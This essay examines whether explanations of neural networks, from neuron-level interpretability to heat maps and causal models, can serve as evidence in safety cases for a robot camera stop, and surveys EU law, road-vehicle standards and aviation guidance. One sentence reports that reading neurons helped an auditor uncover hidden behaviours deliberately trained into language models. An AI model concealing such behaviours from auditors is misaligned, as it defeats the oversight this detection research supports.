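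Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

Shone and Dunlap (November 2026), in Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates each neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the model's output. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron is active in texts on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool called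 John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that reading neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in language models that others had trained further. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

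Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report error figures for one language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the layers they studied, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. They also found some neurons that do mix unrelated things.

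*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, extended the switching-off experiment to 23 language models. It measured how many neurons each model must keep for each piece of text to stop its loss rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. If the same trend held for image networks, one small enough to fit in a robot would have fewer neurons to explain, but a larger share of them would matter for each decision.

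### How much would engineers have to understand?

The percentage of neurons that are readable does not determine a safety integrity level. If people enter the robot's zone ten times an hour, the SIL 3 limit of one dangerous failure in ten million hours allows only one missed person in 100 million entries. That person might activate neurons among the 2–4% that nobody understands, or activate a well-understood neuron in a way its description does not cover.

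Average figures can also hide rare failures. Suppose a language model's average loss is 2 and rises by 2.9%, to 2.058. If the whole increase came from one prediction in a hundred, the loss on each of those would rise by 5.8. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word, so that probability would fall by a factor of about 330.

A safety argument would therefore need a bound on what the unexplained part can do. Suppose engineers can explain all but three of the neurons in the last layer of the camera network. They calculate from each unexplained neuron's weight and largest possible activation that it can change the score by at most 0.05, so the three together can change it by at most 0.15. If the arm stops at a score of 0.5, it is certain to stop whenever the explained neurons alone bring the score to 0.65. But if each unexplained neuron could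 change the score by 0.3, the engineers could guarantee almost nothing from the explanation, although it would still cover the same percentage of neurons. Unexplained neurons in earlier layers are harder to bound because their effects pass through every later layer.

Descriptions of the explained neurons need error bounds too, and those bounds depend on the data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations. A neuron described as "human legs" may respond to every pair of legs in the images engineers examined but stay inactive for a worker in a wheelchair. To find this out, the engineers would have to know which images to add, and they face the same difficulty when they choose test images.

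Most of the new evidence comes from language models, and it may not carry over to perception. Text consists of separate words, and a researcher can write a new sentence to test a description. A camera image changes continuously with light, distance and posture, so the boundary of a concept such as "legs" is harder to put into words. The modified Inception network is the best evidence that image networks can be readable, but Cammarata got this result by changing the design and retraining it. The original design still produces confusing late layers. Developers of a new safety function could choose a more readable design from the start, but those with a finished network might have to replace it.

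A neuron can be readable and still be unsafe. If small networks learn broader concepts, the robot's network might have one neuron for "tall upright object" that responds to both workers and stacked pallets. Engineers could describe that neuron accurately, and the description would show that the network cannot reliably tell people from pallets at that point.

According to clause 9.6 of TR 5469, sufficiently explainable AI, if anyone achieves it, would let developers understand how the model makes decisions and would make possible assurance similar to that of the existing standards. The clause describes requiring this of every Class II system as impractical at present, but recommends partial techniques, such as heat maps of the internal units that contribute to a decision, especially when a system decides differently from what its developers intended. Developers should then check whether the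 extracted explanation agrees with the safety requirements.

TR 5469 warns that an explanation taken from the middle layers cannot justify safe behaviour by itself, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it. For example, a middle-layer neuron might detect legs perfectly, with an activation of 1 when legs are visible and 0 otherwise. If the last layer multiplies this activation by −0.4, visible legs lower the score for "person in the zone" and make the arm less likely to stop.

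## Do explanations supply the evidence that assessors need?

An accurate explanation of a network can still be the wrong kind of evidence for a safety case. The standards for road vehicles are more specific than IEC 61508 about the evidence an AI system needs, so they are a better basis for judging what explanations can contribute.

### The evidence that road-vehicle standards require

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, covers hazards that arise when a part malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, because the specification has a gap or a component performs poorly. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) summarises the causal model behind ISO 21448. A triggering condition in the traffic scene activates a weakness in the system, called a functional insufficiency, and this leads to hazardous behaviour such as failing to brake for a stopped car.

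The same chain could occur in the robot cell. Low sun shines through a window behind a worker (the triggering condition). The training images contained few people lit from behind (the reason for the insufficiency), so the network gives the image a score of 0.3 and the arm keeps moving.

ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to a network that detects stop signs. The developers must justify their choice of AI technology and show that their measures are effective. System engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. From this and the car's braking performance, they derive requirements for the network:

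- It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
- It must avoid reporting a stop sign in more than 99% of the frames in which none exists.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Developers can show that the network meets these figures only by measuring its output on test images, and a heat map would not help. But the first figure does not show how the missed 5% of frames are distributed. If they are scattered, the car still detects every sign, but if they are all the frames of one sign in twenty, it drives past that sign without stopping. An explanation of why the network misses frames might help engineers judge which is more likely.

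The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* provides standard patterns for such a safety case and a process for producing the evidence (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The process has six stages, from setting the scope to monitoring the system in use.

Fresz and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 recommends analysing how interpretable a learned model is, to show that it bases its decisions on relevant data and not on artefacts. Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion in their tests.

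### A ranked list instead of a chain

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), all employees of the chip maker NVIDIA, examined whether explanation methods produce the kind of evidence these documents call for. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, then applied the criteria to six kinds of explanation across seven stages of a system's life, from hazard identification to incident investigation.

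They found a basic mismatch between what ISO/PAS 8800 requires and what SHAP provides. The standard describes a chain that runs from a triggering condition through an error to its consequences, and requires developers to analyse the errors and weaknesses in that chain. SHAP, the method that appears most often in research on explaining automated driving, ranks inputs by importance. For the worker in front of the window, it might rank brightness first and contrast second. Even a more accurate ranking would not show whether brightness lowered the score, or whether the low score kept the arm moving.

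Priyadershi and colleagues base this on a hierarchy of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose the robot's network misses 2 in 1,000 people on the day shift and 20 in 1,000 on the night shift, when the lamps are dim. The lowest level of the hierarchy concerns association:

P(miss | dim lamps) = 0.02

This figure does not tell engineers whether better lighting would help, because the night workers might also wear darker overalls. The middle level concerns intervention, which Pearl writes with the word "do":

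P(miss | do(bright lamps))

The middle level concerns interventions, such as how often the network misses workers after someone turns up the lamps. If the overalls cause the misses, the night-shift miss rate stays at 0.02 after this change. The highest level concerns counterfactuals, such as whether the network would have detected one particular worker if the lamps had been bright. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP and GradCAM at the lowest level and structural causal models, which connect variables by arrows and equations, at the upper two.

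The researchers asked whether each method's type of output could in principle satisfy each of 19 criteria. For each criterion, a method gets 2 points if its output could, 1 if it partly could and 0 if it could not, so the maximum score is 38.

| Method | Type of output | Satisfies | Partly | Fails | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Graph with arrows | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
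| Causal tracing | Traced causes | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual | Changed input that changes the result | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | Reasons the driving model writes out in words | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | Ranked list | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| GradCAM | Heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

For each stage, they then compared the best causal method (one of the first two rows) with the best of the other four:

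gap = (best causal score − best other score) / maximum score

Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain of cause and effect, the size of each effect, control for confounding factors such as the overalls, and a list of triggering conditions. The causal model gets all 8 points and the next best method, the counterfactual, gets 3, a gap of (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. The gap is 50% for both data management and incident investigation.

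Priyadershi and colleagues call a causal method necessary at a stage if the gap is at least 30%, so these three stages qualify. They would still qualify if any single score changed by one step. At the other four stages, the causal methods tie with other methods on safety requirements, verification and runtime monitoring, and score lower than the written traces on model development.

The scores depend heavily on how the researchers worded the criteria. The first criterion for hazard identification requires the output to contain a directed causal path, which a causal model does by definition because it consists of arrows. The researchers acknowledge that a causal model with wrong arrows would still get full marks. Even arrows drawn at random could score 2 points, just as random noise can pass a test of whether a heat map depends on the weights.

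The researchers also did the scoring themselves. They plan to have two or three outsiders repeat it without seeing the original scores, and promise to downgrade any contested verdict.

### The trial on driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on a driving model that takes camera images and produces a path and written reasons for it. They used 1,996 clips of real driving and added seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly covered sensor. Including the undisturbed originals, this gave 79,840 cases. They measured how far the path deviated in each case and repeated the analysis on ten random divisions of the clips.

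Each method produced the type of output the researchers had predicted, but the content was much less encouraging. The researchers describe the match in type as a sanity check, not a validation.

- The causal model connected brightness, darkness and noise to the deviation in all ten divisions. Fog, motion blur, rain and the covered sensor never entered its graph.
- A program that tried to name the cause of a failure from its later effects was right 30.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time.
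- SHAP put the disturbance that was present among its top five features in 52.9% of the failures examined. It was explaining a separate prediction model that accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the deviation, so this result says little about how well SHAP would explain the driving model itself.
- The written reasons changed in only 48.4% of the disturbed cases with the largest deviations.

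All three methods failed on one clip. The researchers brightened the image as the car slowly approached a stop signal, and the car's path deviated by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model's diagnosis was a symptom instead of the cause. The written reasons did not change, but this was expected because the researchers had selected the clip from cases where they stayed the same.

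The missing disturbances are more serious than the wrong diagnosis. The causal model includes an arrow only if a statistical test shows that chance would rarely produce such a strong link. At the 1% threshold, four disturbances failed this test. At 5%, the model included fog, but the other three were still missing at 10%. The researchers attribute the omissions to the test, because the missing disturbances have smaller effects and at least 92% of the entries in their data columns are zero.

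The researchers found that all seven disturbances had an effect by using a much simpler method, which compared the deviation in the undisturbed clips with the deviation in the disturbed ones. An engineer who trusted the graph would have concluded that rain does not matter. The researchers even scored the four missing links as a strength in one respect, since a gap in the graph might point to a gap in the training data, though they note that it might instead mean a weak effect.

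The simple comparison is stronger evidence than Priyadershi and colleagues suggest. They describe it as correlational, useful for screening but no substitute for a causal chain. But they applied the disturbances themselves, to the same clips, so nothing else differed systematically between the two groups. The comparison is therefore a controlled experiment and directly answers Pearl's question about intervention. In the robot cell, engineers could do the same by turning up the lamps on some nights, or by brightening recorded images and rerunning the network on them.

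### What "causal" means in the standards

The three verdicts also depend on how Priyadershi and colleagues interpret standards that require causal evidence. They take this to mean intervention or counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, but say other readings are possible and would favour the causal methods less.

ISO/PAS 8800 supports a looser reading. In the introduction to the August 2024 draft, ISO proposes a "causal model" for understanding where an AI system's insufficiencies come from, and later calls it a conceptual model for reasoning about errors and their causes. Developers use it to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk. An engineer can do this with a diagram and test results, as in the example of the worker in front of the window, without a statistical causal model.

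Other parts of the document support the same conclusion. It includes an example of STPA, a method for analysing how a system's controls could lead to harm, and one step of the method is to identify "causal scenarios". Developers can choose from several analysis techniques, including Bayesian networks, which represent dependencies between variables. An informative annex lists attention and saliency maps among the measures for training. According to Hawkins's account of the requirements, developers may trace a refined safety requirement either to a possible root cause or to a requirement set by the vehicle's engineers.

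The largest gap in the scoring is for hazard identification, and it is also the hardest to justify from this document. According to the draft's introduction, hazard analysis is outside its scope and belongs to the safety engineering of the whole vehicle. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) likewise notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already analysed the system's safety and formulated requirements for it. The criteria for hazard identification still have support from AMLAS and ISO 21448, but one of their main sources covers only later stages.

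The strict reading is right that a safety measure works only if it acts on a real cause. If the robot misses workers because of their dark overalls and its developers install brighter lamps instead, it will miss just as many workers, however well they document the measure. Practitioners interviewed for *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) made a similar point, saying that safety arguments typically rest on causation while AI learns correlations.

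Assessors should probably expect causal evidence, but the standards appear to leave developers free to choose how they obtain it. A ranked list is not enough on its own, but it may be enough if it leads to a controlled experiment, which then becomes the main evidence. The standards could change, since ISS, the Serbian standards institute, already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

### What certification experts expect

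Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew about both AI certification and explanation methods. Few people qualify, so the researchers recruited from their own professional networks. They discarded two further interviews because the participants lacked expertise in one of the fields.

Such a small, hand-picked group cannot show how common an opinion is. But many participants research explanation methods and would benefit if certification relied on them, which makes their doubts more credible.

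They saw high potential in explanations for developers who want to check a model's plausibility, find errors and biases, understand their data better, or discuss the model with domain experts. They saw low potential for explaining AI to lay users and for assuring safety. Almost all of them thought that explainability cannot really be measured, or at least not without user studies. An assessor who had to decide whether a camera network is "explainable enough for SIL 2" would therefore have no scale to use.

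The participants disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected explanations to have little influence, either because performance thresholds would suffice or because explanations of complex systems can never be robust and complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so it should include any method that finds defects. But even they saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification.

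Two participants raised a problem with certification. Certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of the standard, but they assume that the evidence is correct, and no process exists for checking this. A manufacturer of conventional equipment can also submit wrong evidence, such as a stopping time measured with an empty gripper. But an honest manufacturer who suspects a mistake can load the gripper and measure again.

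An honest manufacturer may submit an incorrect heat map as evidence and have no way of noticing, because there is no correct map to compare it with. A dishonest manufacturer can use established methods to produce almost any explanation it likes. Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which is hardly possible today. Or certifiers could examine how the explanations were produced, which would require detailed knowledge of AI and of each explanation method.

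Another participant named two assumptions that certifiers of ordinary software rely on, often without writing them down. The "uniformity hypothesis" is that one test can stand for a group of similar inputs. If the laser-scanner program stops the arm for a person at 1.0 metre, an engineer can expect it to stop the arm at 0.9 metres too. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that software from a capable programmer does not contain completely unpredictable errors. Neither assumption holds for a camera network, because its developers cannot easily say which images are similar in the relevant sense, and nobody programmed its decisions.

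An explanation could in principle restore the first assumption. If engineers knew that the network responds only to the outline of a person, they could test a few outlines and generalise. But they would first have to show that the explanation is correct for all the images in the group, which is as hard as the original problem.

In a follow-up paper, *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber combine these interviews with an earlier study of how German companies in the car, finance and food industries document their AI. They conclude that certification will rest mainly on analysing how developers create a system. Explanations can help to find errors such as biases, but they are not enough to fully answer the question "Is this AI model safe to use?"

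The companies wanted more concrete help, including specific tools and clearly defined performance thresholds. A catalogue of about 160 pages is already the de facto standard for assessing AI in Germany, but practitioners think it is too long and designed more for the final assessment than for development.

Relying on the process would bring AI closer to the way assessors treat conventional software, but without the decades of practice behind it.

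Decker and colleagues found a similar division in 36 interviews with employees of Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Some interviewees wanted certification authorities to test a model as a black box, using data that only the authorities hold. Others expected the authorities to demand that developers understand their models in depth. The interviews also suggested that explanation methods cannot establish a safety claim without other evidence, and that many safety engineers do not know these methods.

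Both studies predate the autumn 2026 work on readable neurons. Some participants in the 2024 interviews hoped that such methods would lead to better explanations, and they might be more optimistic today. The objection about incorrect evidence would still apply to descriptions of neurons.

### "Explainability first"

The strongest statement in favour of explanation comes from Markus Borg, a Swedish software researcher, in the research seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019). Borg argues that for systems based on machine learning, "Explainability first!" should replace the old slogan "Safety first!", at least from the point of view of external safety assessors. Borg calls complete traceability the backbone of a safety case and asks what happens when a trace from a safety requirement ends in a neural network. The trace could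 lead to the code that calls the machine-learning library, the network's architecture, its weights or individual training examples. Borg suspects that assessors might need several of these.

Borg concludes that nobody will certify such systems before developers find ways to explain why they are safe. That is hard to dispute, but it concerns the safety of the whole system, not the reasons for a single output. A definition in the same seminar report makes the difference clear: a representation *E* of some information is an explanation of a subject *X* for a target group *G* if processing *E* makes any representative member of *G* understand *X*.

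For the robot stop, *G* is the assessor in both cases, but *X* differs. A heat map may help the assessor understand why the network gave one image a score of 0.3. To understand why the robot cell is safe, the assessor needs the hazard analysis, the stopping time, the test results and an account of what happens when the network is wrong. Borg demands the second kind of explanation, which a good safety case could provide without heat maps. Read this way, "explainability first" is compatible with the sceptical interviews.

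### Explanations inside a safety case

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) shows in detail how explanations of a model can contribute to a safety case. Its example is a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early can force doctors to reinsert it urgently, and removing it too late prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction is timely.

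The researchers say developers should prefer an interpretable model if its performance is similar to a network's. Their network scored 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, a much simpler model that people can interpret directly, scored 0.827. They judged this difference large enough to justify using the network and explaining it afterwards.

They then used explanations for three purposes.

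**Debugging the training data.** Some patients had needed a new breathing tube within 48 hours, which suggests that doctors had removed the first one too early. The researchers suspected that these patients would teach the network to recommend removal too soon. They trained one network with them and one without, and picked a patient for whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that the patient still needed the ventilator. For the other network, they calculated how much each training example *z* had influenced the error on this patient:

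influence = −∇*L*(patient)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula estimates, without retraining the network, how the patient's loss would change if *z* counted slightly more in training. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who had needed a new tube, and the researchers left this group out of the training data.

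One check of the network against medical knowledge used a feature attribution averaged over all the data. The level of sedation had the most influence, followed by the oxygen supply and the ventilator settings. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost none. These results agreed with published checklists and clinicians' opinions.

To test the network's robustness, the researchers searched for changes to another patient's data that would reverse the prediction. Each of the three counterfactuals they found changed at least five of the 25 features, which they took as a sign that small errors in the data would not easily mislead the network.

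Jia and colleagues put these results into a diagram of the safety argument. The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement, and the branches below it cover the data, the choice of model, the training and the final checks. Each of the three explanations supports one claim, and the measured performance supports others. Ordinary software methods are needed to show that the code is correct and gives repeatable results, and the researchers see no role for explanations there. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient. They would also expect further evidence, often including clinical trials, before anyone used the network on patients.

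An assessor could question all three pieces of evidence further. The influence calculation concerns a single patient, so it is weak evidence for excluding a whole group of patients, and the assessor should check that the test data still include patients like those. The agreement with medical knowledge depends on an attribution method that may be wrong, and a network can use the right features in the wrong way. The search for counterfactuals found changes to five features, but it could have missed a smaller change. Jia and colleagues say that one patient is not enough to show robustness.

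Even so, the diagram shows what the explanations contribute. An assessor who rejects the attribution can see which claim loses its support and ask for other evidence. A more recent scheme, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is similar in this respect. It has seven families of evidence, including "mechanistic" evidence, empirical tests, formal methods and field data.

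### Finding faults and showing that none remain

Explanations are most useful when engineers can check them by other means. Suppose the heat maps for the robot's camera highlight the yellow line on the floor instead of the workers. Perhaps most training images labelled "person" showed someone standing on the line, and the network learned to detect a partly covered line. The engineers can test this by photographing a worker beside the line and a box on it. If the network fails to detect the worker and reports the box as a person, they have found a dangerous fault, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the heat map.

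If a heat map is wrong here, the engineers only waste an afternoon on photographs before finding that the network works properly. A wrong map is more dangerous if they use heat maps to argue that no such fault exists, because a map that wrongly highlights the worker would hide the fault and give them no reason to investigate.

Even perfect heat maps would only weakly support such an argument. If engineers inspect 1,000 randomly chosen maps and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the network relies on a wrong cue in fewer than about 0.3% of similar images. The robot stop's SIL 3 limit is one missed person in 100 million entries. To support that limit in the same way, engineers would have to inspect about 300 million maps, which at 30 seconds each would take roughly 285 years of uninterrupted work.

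Incident investigation is closer to debugging than to assurance. The University of York's *Interpretability techniques* distinguishes retrospective use of interpretability, to understand what went wrong and why, from prospective use, to predict and prevent future harm. After an accident, the investigators know which image the network got wrong. If the robot's controller has stored the image and inference is repeatable, they can rerun the network on edited versions, for example with the window behind the worker darkened or the overalls in a different colour, and see which changes raise the score above the threshold. They can use an attribution to help choose what to change first.

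The engineers learn from the result what made the difference in that image. Before the arm runs again, they still have to find out how often the same cause occurs, correct it, and show with new tests that the retrained network meets its requirement for everyone else who enters the zone.

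## Which regulators require explainability, and for whom?

Most legal texts on explainability concern information for a particular kind of person, so it is only partly true that the law requires explainable networks. Developers need information to find faults, assessors to judge the evidence, operators to work with the machine, and investigators to reconstruct an accident. When a "person detected" sign lights up, a robot's operator learns why the arm stopped, but an assessor learns nothing about the people the network misses.

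The main European texts differ in whom they serve and in how far they bind anyone:

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who receives what | Repeatable or predictable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Law, but the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Users get interpretable outputs and instructions; authorities and assessors get documentation | Consistent accuracy and robustness |
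| Machinery Regulation | Law that applies from 20 January 2027 | Operators learn what the machine will do and why; authorities get records | Behaviour within limits that the manufacturer sets |
| Guidance and draft rules of the EU's aviation safety agency | Not binding | Developers, authorities and investigators get one kind of explanation, pilots and controllers another | Reliable performance within a declared range of conditions |
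| EN 50716 for railway software | Voluntary standard | Assessors get traceable documents | Analysable programs; AI "not recommended" at every SIL |

None of them requires a developer to justify individual weights, and none requires bit-identical outputs.

### The AI Act

Most duties in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component of a product, if the law for that product requires an outside body to assess it.

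Article 13 is the usual basis for the claim that networks must be explainable. It requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as the factory with the robot. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", information that helps to explain an output.

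The article concerns outputs and does not mention weights. The camera network's output is a command to stop the arm, and factory staff can interpret that command with a manual and a warning light. A doctor advised by a network would need much more, because the doctor has to decide whether to follow the advice.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows the system complies and gives authorities and notified bodies (organisations that governments authorise to assess products) the information they need to check this. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters".

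That last phrase is the closest the AI Act comes to a duty to justify weights. It probably refers to the main quantities in the design, though a strict assessor could read it as such a duty. The phrase appears in a list of design specifications, next to what the system is designed to optimise. The strict reading would also exclude nearly every modern image network, but the Act was clearly written for developers who use trained models, since Article 10 sets detailed requirements for training data.

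A notified body can also demand access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, but only if other ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient. This access makes the model transparent to the assessor but does not provide an explanation.

The clearest legal requirement for explanations is Article 86 of the AI Act. It gives a right to an explanation to people affected by certain decisions, for example about credit, that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The right does not cover safety components of products, and the article expressly excludes safety components in critical infrastructure.

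Article 15 covers behaviour, requiring appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance in both throughout the system's life. A network could meet this requirement even if its score changed in the seventh decimal place from run to run. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists unpredictable model behaviour and lack of transparency as separate risks, so a provider cannot rely on an explanation to resolve unpredictability.

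The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products that other EU laws regulate.

The delay came with a narrower definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A camera network that cuts the robot's power clearly qualifies. If the laser scanner remains the emergency stop and the network only slows the arm early to save production time, the network's failure endangers nobody, and the manufacturer can argue that the network is not a safety component.

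The EU's AI Office can now order some companies to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. This power mainly covers systems built on general-purpose models. A company would answer such an order through its staff and records, so the power does not require anyone to build an explainable network.

### Machinery: records, limits and one "why"

The most important change for the robot manufacturer is that the European Union moved machinery to a different annex section of the AI Act. Article 13 and most of the other duties will no longer apply to machines directly. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI affected.

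On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It recognises that software can be a safety component in its own right. It also requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and to assess such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine.

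The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in operation, which would exclude a network with frozen weights, or it could cover any behaviour that came from training. The narrower reading is closer to the wording, but the broader one fits the regulation's purpose better because a frozen network is just as hard to check as one that has recently changed.

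The dispute probably matters less for the camera stop than for other networks. Devices that detect people are on a second list of products, which need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that give a presumption of conformity with the law. EUROGIP notes that none yet deals with AI under the Machinery Regulation, so the camera stop's manufacturer will likely need an outside assessment under either reading.

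The regulation's technical requirements mostly set limits. Faults and logic errors in a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer fixes the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

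These are requirements for predictable behaviour, and a manufacturer can meet some of them without studying the network. A steel end stop keeps the arm inside its movement space whatever the network's weights are. But it does not help with the camera network's main task, because a person who enters the zone is already inside that space.

The regulation's section on ergonomics does require such a machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". The robot could meet this requirement with a display that reads "slowing down: person near zone". The display needs only the network's result, so the manufacturer could provide it without knowing how the network reached that result.

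The regulation requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data on its safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for a year, and authorities may request them to check conformity. The manufacturer must also provide the source code or programming logic of safety software if an authority needs it for this check. For the camera stop, an authority would learn little from the code, because the network's behaviour depends on the weights.

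If the manufacturer stores only a log entry such as "score 0.31, no stop", investigators can confirm that the network missed someone but cannot replay the decision. To do that, they also need the camera image, the software version and repeatable inference. The manufacturer should therefore treat repeatability as part of the recording system, though the regulation does not mention it.

The coming AI requirements could add more, since they must reflect the AI Act's rules on transparency, human oversight and accuracy. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on the Commission's wording. Once harmonised standards for the AI Act exist, manufacturers can rely on those in the meantime.

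### How aviation separated two kinds of explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked on explainability for longer than most regulators. Between July 2020 and May 2021, it ran a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is a later public version of the results and states that it gives no binding advice.

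An earlier joint project produced a development process for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers built and checked a trained model rigorously. The process has no step called explanation. Developers derive requirements, prepare the data, plan and carry out the training, and test the model on separate data. They then transfer the model to the aircraft's computer, verify it again there, and check independently that they used the right data correctly.

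The second project asked whether explanation techniques could fill any gaps in learning assurance. Cima and colleagues noted that specialists use "explainability" and "interpretability" with different and sometimes conflicting meanings. They gave explainability two roles, one in learning assurance and one in human-machine interaction. Their process also requires developers to show that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the training computer to the aircraft, where differences in arithmetic and timing matter.

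EASA's first guidance for AI that assists people, a concept paper, separated explanations by audience. Its single chapter on explainability covered "development & post-ops" explanations for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, and "operational" explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers. In Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA split the chapter, placing the first kind under AI assurance and the second under human factors, alongside questions such as how people and AI share tasks.

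This is the clearest official recognition that the two kinds of explainability serve different purposes. A pilot needs a short explanation within seconds, while a certification engineer can spend weeks on one but has to know whether it holds for future flights.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says that the new issue also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. If the user is absent, nobody receives operational explanations during that flight, but authorities and investigators need their explanations as much as before.

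In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should suit the situation. A developer could provide much of this information in a well-written document, without inspecting the network's internals.

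The same paper suggests questions for authorities to ask developers about the intended function, the choice of data, performance, robustness and monitoring after deployment. Only one question, about the human role, mentions explanations, together with alerts, override and training. For assurance, EASA asks for evidence that the system works safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions, with more evidence where the risk or the reliance on AI is greater.

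All of this is still guidance, but EASA began turning it into rules on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. EASA presents the proposed specifications as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation, but EASA's September 2026 overview lists only the first notice.

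The AI Act affects aviation only through the sector's own rules. Under the 2026 amendment, EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they adopt aviation rules on AI safety components. This wording lets them adapt Article 13 to a cockpit, or to a system with no pilot.

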